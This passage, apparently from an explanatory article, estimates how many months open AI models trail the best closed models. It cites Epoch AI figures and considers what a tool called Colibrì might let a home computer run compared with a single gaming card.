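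But such a person can already use smaller models at full speed. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for benchmark tests.

Without a limit on size, open models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half. If that also applies to Epoch's index, the gap could be closer to eight months.

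The difference between the two estimates suggests that Colibrì could in principle let a home computer run open models roughly two to eight months ahead of those that fit on a gaming card. These larger models would run at a small fraction of the speed, and a model of similar ability would probably fit on the card within a year or so.
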